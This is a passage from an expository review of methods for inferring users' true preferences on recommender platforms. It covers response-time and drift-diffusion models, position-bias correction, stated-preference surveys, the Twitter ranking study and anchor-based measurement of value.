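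In the 2018 working paper, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example where the usual assumption fails. Someone repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20, and her taste for risk varies from one occasion to the next. She takes the sure payment 60% of the time, but she never prefers it by more than 0.83 units of value, while she can prefer the lottery by as much as 2.31. On average, she values the lottery more by about 0.05 units.

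Their theorem assumes that a choice is faster when the difference in value at that moment is larger. Let p be the share of occasions on which someone picks A over B, and let F(t) be the share of her choices of an option that she has made by time t. Her choices reveal a preference for A if, at every t:

F_B(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × F_A(t)

Whatever the time limit, the user must have chosen A within it at least as often as B. The table shows two users who each chose between the same two videos 100 times and picked A 60 times.

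| Choices of A and B made within | 1 second | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | Any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 20 and 10 | 40 and 22 | 55 and 35 | 60 and 40 |
| Second user | 5 and 20 | 20 and 32 | 45 and 38 | 60 and 40 |

If A also leads at every moment in between, the first user prefers A. The second user's record doesn't show which option she prefers, because her quick choices of B may come from moments when she liked B much more. In the lottery example, the fastest choices would all be for the lottery, so the test would be inconclusive, which is better than giving the wrong answer.

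The condition always holds for the preferred option if the data come from a drift-diffusion model or any model of this kind with symmetric noise. An economist who assumes the noise is symmetric therefore loses nothing by using the test.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also prove that, for a single pair of options, their model can fit any record of choices and response times, so such a record can never show that the assumed link between speed and value is wrong. If temptation made someone pick a gossip video quickly, the test would count that speed as evidence that they valued it. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote to the working paper that impulsive tendencies are a complication.

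### Predicting choices nobody has seen

Response times can also help infer a person's preference between two options they have never compared. A viewer who slowly picks a thriller over a comedy, but quickly picks the same thriller over a western, probably prefers the comedy to the western, since the comedy came closer to matching the thriller's appeal. Because response times vary, "slowly" needs a definition. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the right measure is not the mean time but a percentile that depends on how often the viewer made each choice.

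If the noise has the same symmetric shape for every pair, the method predicts an exact probability. Suppose the viewer picks the thriller over the western 90% of the time and the comedy over the western 60% of the time. These choices alone show that she prefers the thriller to the comedy, but not how often she would pick it over the comedy. To calculate that, the method uses the time within which she made 1/(2 × 0.6), or 83%, of her choices of the comedy over the western. If she made 94% of her choices of the thriller over the western within the same time, she should pick the thriller over the comedy 0.9 × 0.94, or about 85%, of the time.

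Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, found that response times can improve predictions of real people's choices. The study compared the standard logistic model, which uses only choices, with a drift-diffusion model that also uses times. *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* reports a similar result for consumer choices. There, the drift-diffusion model's advantage was larger for new consumers than for further choices by the consumers whose data were used to fit it. A platform might therefore time a small group of users carefully and apply what it learns to others.

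Konovalov and Krajbich use the slowest choices to find the point where someone is indifferent. If a person choosing between $10 today and various sums in a month hesitates longest over $14, she probably values $14 in a month about as much as $10 now, whichever she chose. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) extends response-time methods to the preferences of groups in surveys and uses them to measure bias in the answers.

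Better predictions don't solve the inversion problem, though, since impulse may affect both the choices a model learns from and the choices it predicts.

### Learning from products people skip

Most shoppers skip most of the products an online shop shows them, so their choices reveal very little. A shopper who mildly dislikes a lamp and one who hates it will both skip it nearly every time.

Suppose a shopper with a decision threshold of 1.5 sees two lamps. The utility of buying minus the utility of skipping, u, is −2 for the first lamp and −4 for the second. She would buy the first about once in 400 views and the second about once in 160,000, so the shop may never see her buy either. But she would take 0.75 seconds on average to skip the first and 0.37 to skip the second. In large samples, the formulas in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* imply that a shop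 using only her choices would need more than 30 times as many views of the first lamp to estimate her dislike of it as precisely as a shop that also used her response times.

The paper's method scores each purchase as 1 and each skip as −1, then divides the mean score by the mean decision time. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, this ratio equals u/a. It is about −1.33 for the first lamp and −2.67 for the second, which correctly shows that she dislikes the second twice as much. The shop can then fit these ratios to the features of many products and estimate her taste for products it has not shown her.

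A shop could instead concentrate on products the customer finds hard to decide about, where her choices reveal more about her preferences. But she takes longer over those, and the shop doesn't know in advance which products they are.

The researchers tested the method on three datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant, then gave several algorithms a fixed amount of simulated time to find that participant's favourite option. In all three datasets, the algorithm that used response times picked the wrong option less often than the same algorithm using only choices. It did about as well when the researchers didn't subtract the time spent reading and responding. The results are encouraging, but the simulated participants followed the drift-diffusion model exactly, so the tests can't show how much the method would gain with real shoppers,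 or whether it would mistake impulse for preference.

### Strong preference or impulse

If a user taps on a gossip video after 0.4 seconds, her speed is evidence of a strong preference under the drift-diffusion model, so the platform should give the tap more weight. But under the dual-system reading, the platform should give it less weight, because her speed suggests that System 1 chose before System 2 had considered the choice.

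Psychologists use the term "reverse inference" for inferring a mental process from performance, and White and Kitchen (2022) discuss the problem with doing this from reaction times. Suppose an experimenter offers people excellent comedies and dull documentaries, finds that they pick comedies faster, and concludes that comedy appeals to impulse. If she had offered excellent documentaries and dull comedies, she might have found the reverse. To learn about impulse from speed, she would first have to compare choices in which people's preferences were equally strong.

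A quick choice may also mean that the person doesn't care. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) use a model of rational decision-making to predict that people will not spend valuable time on choices that don't matter. They acknowledge that this appears to conflict with studies in which people took longer to choose between lotteries of similar value. Repeating the choice can help distinguish indifference from a strong preference, because someone who doesn't care should change her pick more often. It is less useful for distinguishing a strong preference from a strong impulse, which can be just as consistent.

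The drift-diffusion model can represent impulse as a head start. Suppose that a viewer with a threshold of 1 values a gossip video and a lecture equally, but the sight of the gossip video moves her running total 40% of the way to its threshold before she weighs the options. She will pick the gossip video 70% of the time and take 0.84 seconds on average. A platform that used the simplest model would infer a difference in value of 0.42 in favour of the gossip video from her choices alone, and 0.48 from the ratio of choices to times. The true difference is zero, so adding response times makes the error slightly larger.

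The two readings disagree most clearly about evenly matched options. Suppose a viewer picks the gossip and the lecture equally often, but always picks the gossip faster. The simplest drift-diffusion model can't explain this, because it predicts the same speed for both choices. The theorem in *Time Will Tell* implies that she prefers the gossip, since quick choices reflect large differences in value. In the dual-system reading, she picks the gossip on impulse and the lecture when she stops to think, so she prefers the lecture.

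An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking her a week earlier which of the two she would like to watch. She should usually pick the gossip then too if her speed reflects value, and the lecture if it reflects impulse. The experimenter would need to repeat this with many people and pairs of options, and make the advance choice binding for some people so that they didn't choose lectures just to look studious.

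Another test is to hurry people. In the simplest model, a hurried person lowers her threshold, which makes her choices more random but never changes which option she chooses more often. If u is 0.5 in favour of the lecture, she picks it 88% of the time with a threshold of 2 and 62% with a threshold of 0.5. If hurried viewers mostly chose the gossip, something other than a lower threshold would have to explain the change. In the first film experiment by Agan and colleagues, hurrying appeared to widen the own-group gap, whereas added randomness alone would have narrowed it. Their second experiment did not reproduce the widening.

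There is good evidence that people choose faster when their options differ more in value, including when they choose between money now and money later. But researchers estimated these values from people's choices, so the estimates included any extra pull that immediate money had. Response times are therefore decent evidence of how strongly something attracts a person when she chooses, but a platform needs other evidence to learn whether she would endorse that attraction on reflection.

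### Where people look

People can't choose a search result they haven't noticed. The correction for position bias, which Kleinberg and colleagues count as a successful inversion, grew out of eye-tracking studies of how people browse search results.

A simple form of the correction treats the click rate as the chance that someone looks at a result, multiplied by the chance that they click on it after looking. Suppose 90 out of 100 searchers look at the first result and 45 click on it, while 30 look at the fifth and 24 click on it. The first result gets nearly twice as many clicks, but half the people who looked at it clicked, compared with 80% for the fifth. The fifth is therefore probably the better answer.

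Engineers can apply this by giving each click a weight of 1 divided by the chance that someone looked at the result, a method called inverse propensity weighting. A click on the fifth result then counts about three times as much as a click on the first. The estimate is sensitive to errors in the chance of looking at results far down the page. If 40% of people had actually looked at the fifth result, its estimate would be 60% instead of 80%.

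Position bias is easier to measure than impulse because engineers can move a result without changing it. If they swap the first and fifth results for a random group of searchers, any change in clicks on either result comes from its position. They can't make a gossip story less tempting without changing the story itself.

Even after correcting for position, gaze still depends on things other than preference. A lurid thumbnail may draw the eye wherever it appears, and people may look at something because it alarms them. Gaze is still useful for detecting choices made without looking properly. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* suggests using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable response times from people whose attention had wandered.

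### Hesitation and tolerance

A user may click on something while still unsure whether she wants it. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines hesitation as uncertainty that takes extra mental effort before a user decides whether she is interested. Tolerance is when she opens content out of curiosity, realises she doesn't want it, and carries on anyway. Most recommender systems record both as clicks and treat them as successes.

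The researchers ran two online surveys, with 6,644 and 3,864 people. To avoid suggesting the terms to respondents, they asked about concrete situations, such as clicking on a product without buying it or speeding through a video. Nearly everyone reported hesitation, and respondents said tolerance repeatedly wasted their time and frustrated them. In records from shopping and short-video platforms, users who showed more signs of tolerance were less active.

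That correlation has other possible explanations. Someone who is losing interest in an app for unrelated reasons may click on more things without finishing them. A shopper who opens twenty sofa listings and buys nothing may be comparing them carefully before an expensive purchase.

Zou and colleagues also ran randomised trials on a video platform with millions of users. They trained the recommender to treat signs of tolerance as weak evidence for or against interest, instead of counting them as ordinary clicks. Next-day retention, the share of users who came back the following day, rose by up to 0.67%. The trials support the usefulness of the distinction better than the correlation does. But 0.67% was the largest of several gains, and users may return the next day out of habit.

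Hesitation before a click, like speed, has two conflicting interpretations. In the drift-diffusion model, a long pause means the user was nearly indifferent. In the dual-system reading, it means she stopped to think, which should make the click a better guide to her deliberate preference. Both can be true, since a user may think carefully about two options and find that she likes them almost equally. However, Hausfeld and Resnjanskij cite studies in which longer decisions were associated with more errors, so a platform shouldn't assume that a slow choice was carefully considered.

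### What online timing cannot distinguish

In a laboratory, researchers can show everyone the same two options on the same equipment and ask them to respond at once. Online, a user who takes eight seconds over a post may be reading it slowly, waiting for it to load, talking to somebody or undecided about whether to open it. Boag et al. (2025) stress in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* that such models give valid results only when the task closely matches their assumptions.

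Differences in reading speed can be much larger than the differences in response time that reflect preference. A 200-word post takes 48 seconds to read at 250 words a minute and 60 seconds at 200. That 12-second gap is about 30 times the difference between the shopper's decision times for the two lamps. A platform can reduce the problem by comparing each user's times with their usual times for posts of similar length on the same device, since phones and laptops differ in how quickly they load pages and register a tap.

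Distraction causes larger errors in methods that use mean times. If the shopper skips the first lamp 20 times, usually in about 0.75 seconds, but answers the door during one of those views and comes back after five minutes, her mean time rises to nearly 16 seconds. Dividing by that mean would make her dislike look about a twentieth as strong as it is. Discarding very long times helps, but the platform has to choose a cutoff, and some long times are real hesitation.

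Random delays are less harmful if they are unrelated to what the person chooses. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their test still works with such delays when the noise in people's values is symmetric and has no upper limit. But delays tied to one option can bias the test. If lectures come with long descriptions and gossip videos with a single line, people will choose lectures more slowly however much they like them, and the test may wrongly favour gossip.

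In a feed, it is also unclear when a decision begins. A user may notice a video at the bottom of the screen, decide to watch it while finishing the post above, and tap on it as soon as it comes fully into view. The platform would record a decision time of a fraction of a second, although she had been thinking about it for much longer. Response times would be easier to interpret if they came from a prompt that showed two short options at once, at a moment the platform controlled, rather than from ordinary scrolling.

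## What people say when asked

A platform can also ask a user what she wants. Her answer is a stated preference. Like a choice made in advance, it should be closer to her deliberate preference than a click is. But she may not know what she wants, or may not want to say.

Early recommender systems relied on users' own answers, mostly star ratings, before engineers turned to clicks and viewing time, which are far more plentiful. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, argue that behaviour alone can't show whether people are satisfied with what they do. They recall a talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix, who pointed out that the company's key measure, people watching films, doesn't distinguish between people who get value from the service and people who are addicted to it.

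Ekstrand and Willemsen write that a user who says one thing and does another may misunderstand her own desires, in which case her behaviour is the better guide. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour, in which case recommendations based on it will reinforce what she wants to change. A user who asks for documentaries but watches sitcoms could be in either position, and asking her opinion of what she finishes can help determine which. If she likes the few documentaries she finishes less than the sitcoms, she has probably misjudged her taste. If she likes them more, something other than taste may be keeping her from watching documentaries, although she may also have finished only the best ones.

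Ekstrand and Willemsen accept that behaviour is usually a good guide to what people want in films and shopping. They expect questions to matter most when people want to change, for example by eating better or using less energy, because a record of past meals doesn't show what diet someone is aiming for. Recommending a next step also requires knowing what the person is able to do. They describe an energy-saving recommender that ranks actions by difficulty, from switching off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests ones that fit the user's ability.

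### Which question to ask

Platforms already ask users several kinds of question. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from YouTube, Facebook and Instagram of the first three kinds in the table.

| What the question is about | Example | What it adds to behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with an item | What did you think of this video? | Whether she liked what she finished | Most people give high scores |
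| Worth of the time | Was this post worth your time? | A comparison with other uses of her time | The bar is low |
| Wish to see more | Do you want more posts like this? | What to recommend next | "Like this" may mean the topic, the author or the tone |
| General goals | What would you like to do more of? | Wishes she has never acted on | It doesn't identify an item |
| Forecast of her own reaction | How would you rate this film? | Her view of items she hasn't tried | She may guess wrong |

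People can answer differently about the same item depending on the question. Someone who has just fixed a tap with the help of a video may be very satisfied with it and say it was well worth her time, but not want more videos about taps. A platform that asked only about satisfaction would show her more of them.

When people are asked also matters. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) present the problem as a fictional argument between executives who need one measure for their product to maximise. One proposes measuring engagement and correcting it by occasionally asking users how far they are doing what they most want to do, given their options. He assumes that an addict would say they are not. A colleague objects that people often regret things they wanted at the time, and proposes asking them to look back on their activities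 and rate how well each matched their ideal self.

The company's ethicist distrusts regret too. People who regret an evening of cat videos are comparing it with an evening they didn't have, which they might have regretted more, and those with no regrets may not realise what they missed. Lyngs and colleagues don't settle the argument, and it isn't obvious whether a platform should trust a user's latest answer or an average over a week or a year. The platform could at least ask some users during a video and others the next morning. The timing matters little for kinds of content on which the two groups agree. Reflection may change a preference as well as reveal it, so where the groups disagree, the platform has to decide which answer it is trying to serve.

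### Two Twitter timelines

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people in February 2023 with what they said they wanted. PNAS Nexus published the study in 2025. The researchers recruited 806 US users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked timeline. At the same time, they collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

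The chronological tweets control for which accounts people choose to follow. If someone's ranked timeline is full of angry tweets, she may follow angry accounts, but then her chronological timeline should be full of them too. Participants saw both sets of tweets mixed together in random order. For each one, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They answered further questions about tweets they considered political.

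| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

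Users said they wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones. If their answers followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would score higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time, or 45% if both were political. Yet ranking has a large effect on use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological timeline since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users.

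The overall difference may be small partly because the measure was crude, with only "yes", "no" and "indifferent" as possible answers. Participants also judged tweets one at a time, which could miss benefits of the ranked timeline as a whole, such as catching important news from the previous day. The result for political tweets is stronger evidence of a gap between engagement and stated preference, because random error would shrink a difference but wouldn't normally reverse it.

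### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. These timelines contained less anger and less partisan content than the engagement-ranked ones, and readers felt happier.

But most of the fall in partisan content came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A timeline based on stated preferences may therefore be calmer but more one-sided.

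In the Facebook audits by Agan and colleagues, by contrast, users were equally interested in posts from their own racial or religious group and from others. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. If so, the survey correctly measured what users wanted, and the one-sidedness is a reason to weigh other goals against their wishes. The preference may also reflect the small pool of tweets users could choose from. They might welcome civil tweets from the other side, but engagement had selected about half of that pool.

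In a variant, the researchers broke ties between tweets that a user had scored equally by favouring those without hostility to political opponents. This greatly reduced such hostility and avoided the increase in one-sided content, and the ranking fit the user's stated preferences just as well.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, so the averages may not hold for all users. Participants may also have tired of answering questions about twenty tweets. Because the order was random, fatigue shouldn't have favoured either timeline, but careless answers would make real differences look smaller.

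### What platforms say they have found

A platform can't ask users about every post, so it has to predict their answers. Cunningham and colleagues report how platforms do this, based on a day-long workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Many of the findings come from what unnamed platforms told the group, which outsiders can't check. Others rest on published studies, company statements or leaked documents.

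Five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items. One said its predictions of users' answers typically correlated at about 0.2 with the actual answers. Milli and colleagues had much more information, because they ranked tweets by the answers themselves. If answers followed a bell curve, keeping the top-ranked half of a large pool of items would raise the average answer by about 0.8 standard deviations with perfect knowledge of the answers, but by only 0.16 with predictions that weak.

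Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though other models did not, depending on the wording of the question and the definition of retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of such a correlation. There is, however, public evidence that survey predictions can change what people see. According to internal Facebook documents, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question reduced views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test in 2020.

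Platforms also use quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who is looking at it, for instance as clickbait or spam. When YouTube began ranking "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. At Facebook, randomly chosen users whose feeds used fewer quality scores were more active after a month but less active after two years. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks, which would have been too short to show the benefit in either case.

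Questions about people's overall experience are even harder to use for ranking. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after its 2018 shift towards "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in well-being compared with a group without the change. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A platform would need answers from about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 in each group for an effect of 0.01.

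Users can also state a preference through a control, such as a block button or a "See less often" button. Some researchers use these stated preferences as a reference point for interpreting other behaviour. Most platforms said only a few per cent of people use any control other than following, but even rare signals can be useful. Facebook users gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones, yet when the company used the negative reactions to predict which posts people would dislike, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%.

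Not everyone who leaves a setting alone is content with it. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Some people also use controls to influence others, for example by reporting a post they disagree with so that fewer people see it.

### Forecasting one's own ratings

Psychologists have reasons to distrust people's forecasts of what they will enjoy. In a 2009 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people predicted their reaction to an event more accurately when they knew how a stranger had reacted than when they had information about the event itself. Many recommender systems likewise predict a user's ratings from those of people with similar tastes.

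Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared the two kinds of forecast on MovieLens, the film site whose ratings Anwar and colleagues used. From March 2023 to May 2024, MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they would rate particular films they hadn't seen. They made 26,020 forecasts, and in 551 cases the same person rated the film at least a day later. The researchers compared these forecasts with the site's own predictions and with models they trained on up to 33 million ratings, including everything the member had rated before making the forecast.

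| Source of forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Best combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |

Members were clearly better than the trained models at predicting how much they would like a film. Their advantage in ordering pairs of films could be due to chance, since only 77 members had rated two films differently. Adding members' forecasts to the combined model's inputs cut its mean squared error by 26%. Their earlier forecasts about other films did not detectably substitute for these, so a platform would have to ask about each film it was considering. Asking members how sure they were added little.

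Members might have remembered their forecasts and rated the film to match. Chen and colleagues checked this with 238 films that members said they hadn't seen but had rated at least a month earlier. Forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with these older ratings. The forecasts couldn't have influenced the ratings, although a faint memory of the film may have helped members make them. The trained models did slightly better here, at 0.70 and 0.73. Most of these films were well known and the members had rated many others, so the models had plenty of data.

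The 551 cases were not typical either. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had expected to give five stars, compared with 0.6% of those they had expected to give one. When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of forecast that rarely led to a rating, members kept their lead, but that correction can't account for differences the site didn't record.

The study shows that people know things about their tastes that their past ratings don't reveal, but it doesn't establish that their forecasts capture deliberate preferences, because the later ratings are also self-reports. A member who overrates serious films to seem cultivated might do so both before and after watching them, and her forecasts would look accurate. Asking also produced few forecasts. Members left 98.8% of the 3 million prompts unanswered, and the site had to show about 115 prompts for each forecast it obtained.

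### Requests in ordinary language

A user who wants films with the mood of one she loved, but on a different subject, can't say so with a star rating or a genre filter. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users type such requests and add them to the usual ranking formula:

score = engagement score + w × predicted match with the request

The weight w sets how much the request counts. Using a large language model to score how well each item matches would take a billion judgements per request on a platform with a billion items, so the researchers trained a faster model to imitate such scores. They created 220,000 training examples by having language models write requests and score films against them. The faster model turns each request into a list of numbers once and compares it with a stored list for every film.

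In a simulated test, software tried to make one MovieLens user's recommendations resemble another's. Using typed requests as well as filters for genre and decade closed about 30% to 45% of the gap that remained with filters alone. The software could see the recommendations it was aiming for and revise its request up to three times. Real users have no such target, so they may not do as well.

Carroll and colleagues also had 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, look for films for eight minutes using only the filters and for eight minutes using requests as well. On seven-point scales, participants rated the ease of expressing their preferences at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without, and their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14% without, a difference that could be due to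 chance.

These results are good evidence that people find requests easier than filters for saying what they want. They are weaker evidence about satisfaction, because there were few participants, some were personal contacts of the researchers, and everyone could see which version had the new feature. The researchers didn't check whether people watched the films or were glad they had. People could be typing requests for films they only aspire to watch, just as they can when adding films to a watchlist.

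A request also needs interpretation. The system learned what a "thoughtful" film is from a language model's scores, which may not match what the user means by the word. Some users don't want their requests taken literally. One participant shortened a detailed request after realising, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want".

### Using a small survey to interpret a large record

Kleinberg and colleagues recommend small surveys, which can help interpret millions of clicks because algorithms group users and items by their recorded characteristics. A survey therefore only has to cover the groups, not every individual. In the smart pantry example, a survey might find that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less. The pantry could then treat an empty bag differently in the two households.

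Suppose a video platform asks users about a random sample of views that lasted over 30 seconds. Users say that 80% of the gardening videos were worth their time, but only 30% of the videos about celebrity quarrels. The platform can then count each gardening view over 30 seconds as 0.8 of a worthwhile view and each quarrel view as 0.3, including millions of views it never asked about. Choosing the views at random matters because a small share of users produces most clicks and comments, and the platform would otherwise learn mainly about those users.

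The survey may still have to be large. About 400 answers give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Achieving that for each of the 1,000 combinations of 50 kinds of video and 20 groups of users would take 400,000 answers, or about 33 million prompts at the MovieLens response rate. A model that pools combinations needs fewer answers, but pooling works only if the combinations are similar. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that one survey model worked differently for different content, such as cats and politics, or for different users.

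Kleinberg and colleagues note that the method assumes a stable relationship between preferences and recorded characteristics. A change in design can alter that relationship. Suppose quarrel videos get 1,000 views of over 30 seconds a day, and 300 of those views are worthwhile. The platform then turns on autoplay, and the number of long views doubles because people are slow to stop the next video. If the number of worthwhile views stays at 300, the true share has fallen to 15%, but the model will still use 30% and estimate 600 worthwhile views. The ranking itself can have a similar effect if video makers learn to imitate the features that raise a video's rank.

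A platform can catch both problems by continuing to survey a small random sample and comparing the answers with the model's predictions separately for each kind of content. An overall average can hide errors, because the predictions could be too high for quarrels and too low for gardening by the same amount. The platform should also repeat the survey whenever it changes the design of the feed.

### When answers mislead

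Non-response can bias even a well-designed survey. If 10% of users answer and 70% of those say a video was worth their time, the share among all users could be anywhere from 7% to 97%. The platform can compare the clicks and viewing times of people who answer with those of people who don't, and reweight the answers to correct for the differences it finds. It can also pay a random group to respond, to look for differences that its records don't show. If payment raises the response rate to 50% and the share saying "yes" drops to 55%, the original respondents were unusually positive.

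People may also give the answer that makes them look good, a tendency called social desirability bias. Workshop participants said that "Does this post make you angry?" often gets different answers from "Do you think this post would make people angry?". Survey researchers sometimes ask about other people so that respondents can be frank, but a difference between the two answers is only weak evidence of bias, because other people may react differently from the respondent.

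A list experiment is a cleaner test of whether people hide a preference when asked directly. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I enjoy watching strangers argue". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 1.4 and 1.7, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% of people enjoy the arguments. If only 10% admit it when asked directly, the direct question misses most of them. The method gives estimates only for groups, since it never reveals one person's answer.

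A platform can detect the effects of wording by giving different versions of a question to random groups. It should also look at how the answers are spread. Participants at the workshop said people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, which makes it hard to tell good posts from excellent ones. YouTube has used a scale with one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

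Cunningham and colleagues observe that a company can also exploit wording by trying out questions until an innocuous one justifies a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the match did not independently confirm that users disliked those posts. Publishing the question and the planned analysis before seeing any answers would guard against this.

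Memory is a problem for surveys that look back over several days, such as Meta's survey about bullying, nudity and other bad experiences in the past week. A platform can ask people something it already knows, such as how often they opened the app yesterday, and see how far off they are. It can also ask one random group about a visit immediately afterwards and another group a week later. If the later group reports fewer bad experiences, people may have forgotten the milder ones.

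People with good memories and nothing to hide may still not know why they chose something. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often have little access to the mental processes behind their choices, and explain them with whatever reason seems plausible. Meta's setting for like counts would be a good way to test this. The default changed which setting many people ended up with, so researchers could ask users in both groups why they had kept theirs. If hardly anyone mentioned the default, their explanations would be missing an important cause. People can be wrong about why they clicked on a video and still be right that they don't want another, so a platform should trust what people say they want more than their reasons for what they did.

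## Combining many signals into one estimate of value

A platform may know that a user clicked on a post, spent twelve seconds on it and replied, but it needs a single number to decide how high to rank similar posts. Most platforms predict each behaviour, multiply each prediction by a weight and add up the results. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked documents that describe TikTok's score as a sum of this kind, over likes, comments, plays and playing time. Employees usually choose the weights, based on trials, user surveys and their own judgement.

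Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed estimating from data how much evidence each behaviour provides of what a user values. They borrowed from measurement theory, which social scientists use to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as quality of life or political ideology. The researcher represents what they want to measure as a latent variable, which isn't in the data, and specifies how it relates to the observed variables. Here the latent variable V is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if she doesn't. The platform estimates the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did, and can rank items by it.

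No log records value (V), so the researchers needed an anchor (A), a behaviour whose relation to value they assumed they knew. They chose presses of Twitter's "See less often" button, assuming that nobody pressed it on a tweet they valued. They then used these presses to interpret all the other behaviours (B).

### How an anchor works

Suppose that users value half of the items they see. They never press the button on an item they value, and they press it on 4% of the items they don't, whatever else they did with the item. The platform can calculate that 4% from its logs, because users press the button on 2% of all items and all those presses fall on the half they don't value.

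Now suppose users retweet 10% of all items, and both retweet and press on 0.04% of all items. Since they press on 4% of unvalued items, items that are retweeted but not valued must make up 0.04% ÷ 4%, or 1%, of the total. The rest of the retweeted items, 9% of the total, are valued, so a retweeted item has a 0.9 probability of being valued. The table gives the same calculation for clicks.

| Behaviour | Items with the behaviour | With the behaviour and a press | With the behaviour but unvalued | Chance that the user values the item |
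|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retweet | 10% | 0.04% | 1% | 0.9 |
| Click | 30% | 0.48% | 12% | 0.6 |

The assumption that users value half of the items is a guess. If they valued three-quarters, the estimates from the same logs would be 0.95 for a retweet and 0.8 for a click. The guess affects the size of the estimates but not their order, so retweets would still be better evidence than clicks.

The general theorem works in the same way. For any combination of behaviours b, there are two unknowns, the share of items that have b and are valued, and the share that have b and are unvalued. The logs provide two equations:

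b and pressed = P(press | b, valued) × (b and valued) + P(press | b, unvalued) × (b and unvalued)

b and not pressed = P(no press | b, valued) × (b and valued) + P(no press | b, unvalued) × (b and unvalued)

A platform that knows the press rates can solve these, and there is only one solution as long as the press rate for valued items differs from the rate for unvalued ones. That difference is the researchers' first assumption. Two more assumptions reduce how much the platform has to know about the press rates:

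- Pressing the button doesn't influence any other behaviour, usually because it is the last thing the user does with an item. The press rate then depends only on value and on the behaviours that directly influence pressing.
- Once a user has pressed, her earlier behaviour gives no further information about value. This is automatically true if nobody ever presses on an item they value.

The researchers used a Bayesian network to show which behaviours influence which. In this kind of diagram, an arrow from one event to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. For instance, an arrow runs from opening a tweet to replying, because a user has to open the tweet before replying.

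### Comparing random with chosen items

On Twitter, unlike in the example, clicking on an item made users more likely to press the button, probably because they wanted to see a tweet before judging it. If users press on 8% of the unvalued items they click on, and on a smaller share of those they don't click on, they will both click and press on 0.96% of items. A method that used the average rate of 4% would estimate that 24% of items were clicked and unvalued, and that a click implies value with a probability of only 0.2. If the rate after a click were 12%, the method would estimate more unvalued clicks than total clicks and give a probability of −0.2, a sign that the network is missing an arrow.

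After adding an arrow from clicking to the button, the platform has to find out how often users click on items they value and on items they don't. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimate this by comparing items a platform sent at random with items its algorithm chose. They assume that users treat a valued item the same way in both sets, so the sets differ only in how many valued items they contain. For Twitter, they assumed that users valued none of the random items and half of the chosen ones.

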